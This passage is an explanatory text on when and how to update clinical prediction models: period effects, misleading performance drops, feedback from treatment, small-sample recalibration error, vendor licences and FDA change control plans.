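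The method assumes that the change in care shifts the death rate equally in every group. If better care helped the controls more than it helped patients on A, the indirect estimate would be wrong. The equivalent in a prediction model is to add admission year as an input without interactions, so that the period can change the baseline risk but not the other inputs' weights. However, trial data already cover the periods being adjusted for, whereas predicting next year's outcomes requires next year's period effect. The best available guess is the latest period effect, which recalibration on recent patients supplies.

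### How updating can go wrong

A fall in measured performance doesn't always mean that the model needs updating. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one case. From February 2021 the median rose to 136, because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader population. Among the original population it was still only 22, so retraining would have addressed the wrong problem.

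The hospital also uses a readmission model to judge its own quality of care. In the last year of the study, readmissions may have fallen relative to the number the model predicted. This could mean the model had lost calibration or the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions. If care had improved, recalibrating on local patients would hide the improvement. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend maintaining models centrally when they are used for quality comparisons and locally when they guide the care of individual patients.

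A successful model can also distort the data used to retrain it. Suppose a hospital acts on predicted risks above 20%, and a group of patients has a 30% risk without treatment. The model flags them, staff treat them, and only 15% have the event. A model retrained on these records estimates a 15% risk for such patients and stops flagging them, so the next ones go untreated and their risk returns to 30%. False alarms can instead raise the estimated risk if an alert makes clinicians more likely to record the diagnosis. The review by Guo, Pfohl and colleagues cites simulations of such feedback, in which refitting on all available data gave better protection. Davis and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop updating methods that are robust to the effects of treatment.

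Even the simplest repair, recalibrating the intercept, is imprecise when samples are small. For a rare outcome, the standard error of the recalibrated intercept is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. With 25 events, the 95% interval for the correction runs from about a third below the estimate to about half above it on the odds scale. Narrowing this to 10% either way takes about 420 events, or 42,000 admissions for an outcome that affects 1% of patients. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could pool their data to monitor and update models together.

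Davis and colleagues note that licences for commercial models can forbid hospitals from recalibrating or retraining them, and that vendors often document their training methods too poorly for a hospital to repeat. A hospital that finds drift in such a model can report it, wait for a new version or switch the model off.

Regulators also limit how models that count as medical devices can be changed. Subasri and colleagues criticise the rules for not clearly defining which parts of a continually learning system may change after authorisation. In the United States, a law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, so that the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application each time. Under the agency's final guidance for AI software, from December 2024, the plan should include a description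 of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. Yearly recalibration by a fixed procedure would fit such a plan more easily than automatic retraining of a network after every alarm.
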